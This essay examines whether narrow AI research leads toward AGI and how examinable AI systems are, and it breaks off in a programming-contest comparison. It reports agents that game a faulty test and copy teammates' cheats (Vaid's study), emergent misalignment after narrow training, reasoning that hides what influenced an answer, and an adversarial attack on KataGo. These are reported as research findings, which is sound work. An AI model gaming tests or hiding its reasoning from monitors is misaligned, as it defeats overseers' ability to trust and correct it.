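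The series from AlphaGo to AlphaZero is a clear example of a narrow project becoming more general step by step, but only its method became general. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the network that had learned chess could not play Go. None of these programs became a language model. Developers of language models do use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but that method is decades older than AlphaGo. The series probably did more to attract money and researchers to large-scale learning than to supply parts for general models.

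Each step also removed something people could recognize. A Go player can often guess why a program that learned from human games prefers a move, but self-play can lead to strategies that no person has used. Researchers later found some familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but they had to search for them because nobody had put them there.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton considers this pattern typical of AI. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and a program full of human knowledge is often too complicated to benefit from the extra power. Its progress levels off, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers prefer to build in human knowledge.

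Sutton draws his evidence from speech recognition and computer vision as well as chess and Go. In a speech competition in the 1970s, teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams that used statistics and more computing. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later got much better results from deep networks.

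Four cases chosen by one person can't establish a general law. Games provide unlimited practice and a clear winner, which suits search and learning unusually well. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's insight keeps proving correct but asks where it stops applying. Sutton admits that vision networks still have some human assumptions built in, such as convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites a review of 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference that found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. That sample is much larger, but it comes from one of the four fields Sutton chose.

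Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and compared how much computing each design needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing levels of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scales. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, as expected from Sutton's argument. But LSTMs also learn from data and contain little human knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that built-in knowledge caused the difference.

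If Sutton is right, the third part of the three-part claim is doubtful for any examinable design that depends on built-in human concepts. Expert systems depended on them entirely, and Sutton expects such designs to be outperformed. His argument applies less to a system of separately trained parts, because developers can assign each part a task without specifying how to do it. But in machine translation, a single trained network replaced a system of separately tuned components, which is a discouraging precedent for this kind of design too.

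The lesson suggests that a project that builds knowledge of one subject into a program should bring AGI little closer, while one that finds a better way to use computing power could bring it much closer. A funder may not be able to tell in advance which kind a project is. For example, a method for translating long sentences would have looked safe to fund in 2014.

### Dead ends and other routes

Tracing today's general models backward finds only the projects that contributed to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teams built narrow systems in the 2010s and five produced something general models now use. Working backward finds only those five, which makes narrow projects look far more productive than they were. Starting from all 1,000 would show that a typical project contributed nothing, even though the field as a whole contributed a lot. It would also include teams that gave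 up on general AI for narrow work, as Voss and Jovanović describe, though these teams are hard to identify because abandoned plans leave few records.

We can't know whether general models would have arrived without the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, names three earlier designs that also aimed to reduce step-by-step calculation. A combination of several copies of one of these, ConvS2S, scored within about half a BLEU point of the transformer on English-to-French translation, but needed about 50 times as much computing to train. Such rivals make it more likely that somebody would have found a substitute. But ConvS2S was itself a translation system, so it doesn't show that general AI could have been developed without translation research.

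If nobody had found a substitute for the transformer, the delay would have been roughly four years, according to an estimate based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures. They calculate that by 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a 352-fold increase in computing. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an increase of that size takes about 4.2 years. LSTMs with 2023 computing budgets would therefore have performed about as well as early transformers with 2019 budgets.

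The true delay could have been longer, because this estimate counts calculations and ignores the time LSTMs lose by doing them in sequence. The estimate also extrapolates from networks with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. A better recurrent network or a faster rise in spending would have shortened the delay. A delay of about four years could determine whether AGI appears by 2035.

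## Experiments on whether narrow training produces general ability

Researchers can give narrow training to only one of two identical copies of a model and compare the results. They can't make the same comparison for history, because they can't observe how AI would have developed in the 2010s without translation research. In these experiments they look for transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. If narrow training often transfers widely, people who build narrow AI may be building general ability whether they mean to or not.

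### How researchers measure transfer

In a typical experiment, researchers test a model on many kinds of task, train it on one of them, and test it again. They also need a control, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the subject of the training. For example, a model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer will then raise its scores on almost every task. To measure how much of the gain comes from such effects, researchers give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on a different subject and compare the two copies' gains.

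Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured transfer from mathematics with an index:

100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

If mathematics scores rise by 50% and programming scores by 10%, the index for programming is 20. A negative index means the other skill got worse.

### Training on mathematics

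Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a foundation model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions that a larger model had written, after the researchers removed those with wrong answers. Another copy used reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
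|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies did much better on this mathematics test. The copy trained by imitation became worse at programming and following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning became better at programming and kept its ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 models released by other developers.

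The reinforcement learning copy's transfer index on the non-mathematical reasoning tests was 79.6, but it would be about 15 without the planning test, where the score rose about sixfold from 10.7%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model on the same planning test. Much of the apparent gain in planning may therefore reflect how the original researchers ran the test.

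The same narrow training can improve an unrelated skill in one model and worsen it in another. Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on the Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3, using the same mathematics data. The Qwen model improved at programming (from 29.4% to 35.3%) and science (42.4% to 47.3%) but got worse at following instructions (66.2% to 59.6%) and using tools (30.9% to 22.7%). Gemma hardly changed at programming, got slightly worse at science, and improved at using tools (43.3% to 52.6%).

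Imitation doesn't always harm a model's other abilities. Gemma got worse on every non-mathematical test when it imitated solutions written by a Qwen model, but the Qwen student improved on some. In *ROSS* (2026), a Qwen model that imitated its own correct mathematics solutions got better at programming and following instructions. The harm seems to come partly from copying a different model's way of writing.

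Transfer between two subjects also depends on which one the model is trained on. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The table gives each copy's gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
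| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training brought out that ability. The science column shows why controls matter. The model started at about 10% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and part of its gain was probably just learning to give one.

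Narrow training can also undo earlier training. After science training, one copy of the model scored 38.3% on science. Its science score fell to 25.4% after Yang and colleagues trained it on mathematics.

Transfer can also come from the model that supervises the training. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models answered programming or science questions and learned from a teacher model's feedback. They generally got better at mathematics although they saw no mathematics questions. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject, so a gain that seems to come from training on programming may come from the teacher.

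### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

A higher score after training can mean that a model has learned something new, or that it more often does something it could already do. Researchers can tell these apart by allowing many attempts at each problem. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the Qwen model's success on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 90% and the trained one 83%. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the untrained model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

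They also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to that question. For one programming question, the untrained model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

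Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which training removes the strategies it doesn't reward and leaves the others in their original proportions. If S is the set of strategies that survive and M is the set that works on a new task, the chance of choosing one that works changes from P(M) to

P(S and M) / P(S).

Suppose a model would use strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers), and that mathematics training, by rewarding only A and B, eliminates C without changing the ratio of A to B. If only B works on the new task, the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If only C works, it falls from 0.2 to zero. The example assumes the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, so it leaves out any improvement in execution.

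If narrow training mostly brings out existing abilities, much of the resulting ability comes from the earlier general training, and transfer scores overstate how much the narrow project adds to general AI. The project still adds something by making those abilities more reliable, since a system that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless somebody can pick out the right answer.

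Working habits may transfer more widely than knowledge does. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requirements the model met, but on tasks that changed existing software it fell to zero if the model broke any working feature. The model improved on all six outside programming benchmarks they tried. On one that includes scientific computing and security, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On another, which involves building complete systems that take hours to finish, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

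Mehta and colleagues read the model's attempts from before and after training and concluded that it had gained little knowledge. They found that it had instead learned to meet every requirement, to base its tests on the request instead of its own code, and to avoid breaking what already worked. These habits are useful in almost any job. In an earlier project, the same group trained a model on office work with no programming, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that a small amount of it has a large effect.

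### Narrow training that changes behavior elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect with other narrow data and with reinforcement learning. They also found a pattern of activity inside the models, associated with toxic characters, that predicted whether a model would show the effect.

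Narrow training can have a large effect on a model's answers about other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained narrowly in medicine, finance or sports. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to 168 prompts outside those subjects were misaligned.

One possible cause of emergent misalignment is that a model trained on bad answers learns to be bad in general. Another is that any further training weakens the model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the answers to chemistry questions that readers of a public website had rated highest, and another on those rated lowest. Both models became broadly misaligned, but the low-rated answers had more effect, which suggests that both causes contribute. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment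 in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues did so with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that some reversals looked almost immediate because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

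Emergent misalignment doesn't show that narrow training brings AGI closer, because a model that turns malicious hasn't learned to do more tasks. It is more relevant to whether people can examine a system made from narrow services. If a company makes a service by training a foundation model on narrow data, the training may also change behavior the company didn't intend to change, and reading the data may not reveal this. According to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could cause misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

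### Narrow training from scratch

Almost all of these experiments start with models already trained on a large part of the internet, so they provide little evidence about narrow systems trained from scratch. Two teams instead trained new models from scratch, first on a narrow exercise and then on ordinary text.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained very small transformers on sequences of correctly paired brackets. After the same later training, these models found an item in a long list 98% of the time, compared with 10% for models that had skipped the brackets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences from the best exercise for each task, which kept the symbols but destroyed their structure. Larger models that began with exercises of this kind needed up to 45% less ordinary text to reach the same performance.

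In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on moving patterns on a grid, where each cell changes according to its neighbors. Every sequence followed a different hidden rule, so to predict the next step, a model had to work out the rule from the previous steps. Models with up to 3 billion parameters then learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with the patterns worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary text. But the gains in reasoning were small. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

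This is good evidence that a narrow exercise can make general training more efficient, but neither exercise produced general ability without the training on text that followed. The researchers also chose exercises they expected to help, whereas companies choose narrow tasks because customers will pay for them, so a product such as a spam filter might contribute nothing to general ability.

The effect on AGI's date is harder to estimate. With computing budgets growing about 4.1-fold a year, a 1.6-fold saving equals about four months of growth. AGI would arrive four months earlier only if the saving also held for the largest models, if computing power were the main obstacle, and if developers had no other way to get the same improvement.

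### When a narrow skill needs broader training

A narrow skill can also depend on broader training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task. Each input contains 64 digits, each 0 or 1, and four switches, each linked to its own group of four digits. When only one switch is on, the network has to say whether that switch's group contains an odd number of ones. When all four are on, it has to say whether the 16 linked digits together contain an odd number of ones.

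The 16-digit task is very hard to learn directly. The network has to work out which digits matter, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Finding 15 of the right digits doesn't help, because the last one can always reverse the answer.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-digit task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four simpler tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it, most of them within 200 million examples. A network can learn the four simpler tasks first and then combine their answers, and combining them is no harder than another four-digit task.

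This shows that a narrow skill can depend on simpler skills that its own training data don't teach efficiently. It doesn't show that the skill needs general ability, because the "broad" training consisted of four easier versions of the same exercise. A developer who knew what the simpler skills were could teach them and still end up with a narrow system. For many real tasks, such as writing software for a hospital, nobody has a full list of the simpler skills, and training on nearly everything is a convenient way to include them.

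Michaud and colleagues describe the exercise as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero learned each game by training on that game alone. So some strong narrow systems can be built without first training a general model, but the experiments don't show how common these systems are.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

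If a narrow skill does need broad training, developers could train a general model and then keep only the part they want. Michaud and colleagues compared three ways of making a small specialized model:

- **Training from scratch** uses only examples of the narrow task.
- **Distillation** trains a new small model to match a large model's outputs on that task.
- **Pruning** removes parts of an existing model, ideally those that matter least to the task, and then retrains what is left.

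Pruning did best. In recognizing handwritten even digits, it produced smaller networks than the other methods at the same accuracy. In predicting Python code, pruning a language model with about a billion parameters required less data to reach a given performance than distillation or training from scratch.

But Michaud and colleagues had trouble removing unwanted skills completely. In the artificial exercise, they pruned networks as far as they could while keeping one skill, but a little retraining often partly restored another skill they had meant to remove. Adding a penalty that pushed unneeded neurons toward zero before pruning solved this in the small networks. In the language model, removing parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The knowledge of Python was apparently spread throughout the network. The researchers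 also did not test what else the pruned language models could do, so they showed that the models were smaller and good at Python, but not that they were narrow.

Pruning is efficient for someone who already has a general model, but the comparison also leaves out the cost of training that model. If the best narrow systems come from general models, narrow AI isn't a way to avoid building general AI, and funding narrow systems may help fund the general models behind them. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, recommend building expert skills on top of general models and using the data from that work to improve the models further. They present this as a faster route to AGI but offer no experiment to show that it would be faster.

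What general ability consists of partly determines how well narrow systems can work without general ones. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to transfer only the ones they need. Alternatively, its ability may come from a single method that it applies to everything, in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build. The spread of gains in the mathematics experiments fits either, since those gains could come from a shared method or from several skills that many tasks use.

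## Experiments on how well people can examine AI systems

The hope that narrow AI will lead to an examinable AGI depends on people being able to examine narrow systems. Researchers have tested this closely on programs that play chess and Go, which are among the narrowest AI systems.

### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers had already found recognizable concepts inside other networks, such as a neuron in an image classifier that responds to snow. But people had made the data and chosen the categories for those networks, which might be where the concepts came from. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether such concepts also appear in AlphaZero, a good test because it taught itself without seeing any human games.

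The network passes a chess position through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict a chess concept from the numbers z at one layer:

g = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + … + w_16384z_16384 + b.

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. For a concept with a numerical value c, such as how freely a player's pieces can move, the researchers scored the probe on 30,000 new positions:

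r² = 1 − [sum of (c − g)²] / [sum of (c − average c)²].

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Many of the concepts came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, the conventional chess program. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

A probe with thousands of weights might succeed by luck, so the researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers. They trained others to predict the concepts directly from the board. The board already contains all the information about a position, so a probe reveals something about the network only if the network has made a concept easier to extract than it is from the board.

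AlphaZero had learned many of the chess concepts the researchers tested for, and they could watch these concepts develop during training. At first, AlphaZero's judgment of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and the safety of the king became important only much later. A second training run followed nearly the same course.

This is good evidence that a self-taught network can develop concepts people recognize, but it explains only part of AlphaZero. The probes could find only concepts that somebody had thought to look for, and they usually reconstructed even those incompletely. They also measured correlation, so the network might contain information that a king is in danger without using it to choose a move. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a similar study of a program that plays the board game Hex, therefore added tests of the program's behavior. McGrath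 and colleagues also left out the search through possible continuations, which AlphaZero combines with the network to choose its moves. They describe their results as "far from a complete understanding" of the system.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero may use concepts that humans have no name for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts using both its neural network and its search over possible moves. They looked for the simplest patterns of numbers in the network that could account for a deliberate sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn to use it.

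The researchers turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before.

People can therefore learn something from a narrow network that plays better than they do. But the researchers had already discarded any concept that the other program couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may also have chosen it for a different reason. And these students were among the best chess players in the world, so a concept they can grasp may be too hard for most people who would have to oversee such a system.

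### The hole in a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The opponent gets KataGo to connect its stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time, even with ten million steps of search before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

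KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 program. After the developer added more examples, another version won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, which searched 16 times as deeply in that test. People find these positions easy to play correctly.

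Go has simple rules, a visible board and a clear winner, but these didn't reveal the weakness. The researchers found it by attacking the program, and only later examined the network's internal activity on rings of stones. *Transparency and AGI safety* gives one reason for wanting to understand a system's internal computation, which is that attacks can't show that no other weakness exists. The article also says that people are nowhere near understanding that computation exactly.

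Narrowness did make KataGo's failure easier to recognize. Nobody had to understand its reasoning to be sure that it had lost, just as nobody has to understand a program's reasoning to accept a computer-checked proof. It is much harder to tell whether a general model has given bad advice about a company's strategy.

### Language models made to be readable

Researchers can also design a network to be readable from the start. In an ordinary network, each neuron has many connections and may take part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most connections have a weight of zero and so have no effect. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest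 models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. To find the circuit for a task, meaning the part of the network that performs it, the researchers disabled as much of the rest as they could by freezing it at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

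The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. Later in the network, an attention mechanism copies the kind from the earlier mark. The model still does the task almost perfectly when only these nodes are active. In general, disabling only a task's circuit badly damages the model's performance on that task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. In a simplified example, two brackets in 10 symbols would give a signal of 0.2, but two in 100 would give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a very long list with one bracket when it needed two. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this weakness by examining the network,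 whereas those studying KataGo had to play against the program to find one.

However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At their recent growth rate, computing budgets take roughly three to five years to increase that much. Gao and colleagues also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

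People have also interpreted very little of even these small models. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked out each by hand in about a day. More complex behavior might need circuits too large for anyone to follow, or have no simple explanation. A circuit that can do a task alone may also not be what the whole model uses. Gao and colleagues accept that their test for this is imperfect, and a later critique argued that such circuits may be easy to interpret but fail to reflect how the model works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which cites that critique, examines single weights, an even finer level of detail.

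A readable model could still help people study an unreadable one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. They changed the sparse model's number for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change to how the models end a line of code had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse models of this kind for narrow but important behavior, such as deception. Narrow AI could then make a general model easier to examine without becoming part of the general model's design.

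### Reading what general models write

Unlike AlphaZero, general language models can write out their reasoning in words before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does. In this respect, general models may be easier to examine than a narrow network that outputs only a chess move.

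But the written steps may not match the computation behind the answer. If a problem is easy enough, the model can solve it internally, whatever it writes beforehand. For a harder problem, it may need to write down intermediate results to use later. This suggests that people should be able to trust written reasoning at least when the model needs it to reach the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is right. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and the written reasoning ought to mention the hint. In many experiments, it rarely did. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures even when the model needed the written steps to reach its answer. For example, a model might have to write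 out a long calculation of a borrower's risk and still not mention that the borrower's name affected the result.

Readable reasoning may also be a side effect of current training. Models first learn from text written by people, and developers used to refine them mainly with human judgments, so their writing stayed close to human writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning on final answers does not specifically reward a model for keeping its steps readable. As developers do more of this training, the steps could drift from ordinary language.

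Better basic training causes a further problem. Developers often measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_n, its perplexity is

1 / (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n).

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts words, so a better model has a lower perplexity. A model that gave two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models with lower perplexity after basic training can reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text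 written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows.

A model with either ability isn't necessarily hiding anything, and Wang, Low and colleagues call the abilities imperfect proxies but still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. It also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which reuses the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes a word. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening.

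This trend counts against the three-part claim, because better prediction of text helps make models more general but also makes their written reasoning a less complete record. Developers can lessen this problem, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its written reasoning. On three benchmarks, monitors that read this reasoning became better at predicting whether the model would behave safely. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though the extra reasoning takes more computing.

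### When agents behave differently in a group

Experiments can also test the concern that examining a modular system's parts doesn't reveal how the whole will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run its code against a set of tests. One faulty test expected a wrong answer, so all correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever it recognized that test's input.

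Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where a label showed whether the system had accepted each piece. In many of the experiments, Vaid put the same cheating code into the record and changed only one thing about it, such as the label. A program flagged suspicious code, and a language model checked it without knowing which condition the agent had been in. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

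| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI agent | 34% |

The reviewing agent rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read, but a third of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Someone who tested a single copy of this model would have concluded that it seldom cheats, and would have badly underestimated how often a team of copies does.

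Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may simply show agents a method that works. Both seem to matter. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, without showing them a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Vaid also looked inside a small open model for internal signs that cheating was permitted. The signal was stronger when the cheat had an "accepted" label than when it had none, but the margins of error overlap.

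In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating in the group therefore depended on details of the task as well as on the agents and their connections.

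The effect isn't universal, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were unusual because honest work could never pass every test. When agents can succeed honestly, they have less reason to copy a cheat, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. The agents were also general models with narrow jobs, as the members of a patchwork AGI might be, rather than narrow systems.

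The study shows why researchers should not examine parts only in isolation, but it also shows an advantage of modular systems. Vaid could trace much of the cheating to one label or one sentence because the agents communicated through a record that people could read and edit. If the same influence had passed between parts of a single network, researchers would first have had to find it among millions of numbers.

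### Narrowness, size, sparsity and modularity

Of these four properties, sparsity has the best evidence. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that had learned from the same kind of data and were equally good at predicting it, so neither narrower training nor lower ability can explain the sparse models' smaller circuits. The ordinary models were small and had trained only on Python code, but their circuits were still much larger, so being narrow and small did not make them easy to read.

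When Gao and colleagues made a sparse model wider without adding nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. The benefit seems to come from having few active connections rather than a small network. OpenAI's finding about smaller models concerns their written reasoning, so it doesn't show that people can follow the computation inside them.

The evidence for modularity covers only a system's layout and the messages between its parts. Vaid's experiments suggest that readable messages help people find the cause of a failure, though the experiments did not include a single-network system for comparison. They also show that people have to test the whole group of parts.

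None of these experiments isolates the effect of narrowness. Researchers could do so by training two models of equal size and sparsity, one on Python code and the other on text of every kind, and comparing the circuits each uses to close a quotation. Until then, the best argument for narrowness is that it makes a system easier to check from outside. Researchers can look for chess concepts that players have named over centuries, and can judge a Go system by whether it wins, but the insides of AlphaZero and KataGo remain mostly unexplained. Building another narrow system as an ordinary dense network therefore does little to increase the chance of an AGI that people can examine. Building it from sparse networks, or from parts that exchange readable messages, might do more. But customers who want only a good forecast or translation have little reason to pay for the extra computing that sparsity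 requires.

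## Specialised and general systems in use

Customers pay for systems that do a job well more often than they pay for a readable design for its own sake. Developers have often built both a specialized system and a general one for the same job, so researchers can compare how well each performs, what it costs to run and how easily people can check its work.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the clearest comparison, though the three models it covers are now old. The first, o1, was a general model that had learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. OpenAI adapted it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and called the specialized version o1-ioi. OpenAI trained the next general model, o3, with much more reinforcement learning but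 gave it no strategy for contests.

OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on hard programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among its answers. For each part of a problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran them on test inputs the model had generated and grouped programs with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups, using penalties that engineers had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

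| | o1 | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the contest website CodeForces | 1673 | 2214 | 2724 |
| Percentile among human competitors | 89 | 98 | 99.8 |
| IOI 2024 score, with 50 submissions per problem | – | 213 | 396 |

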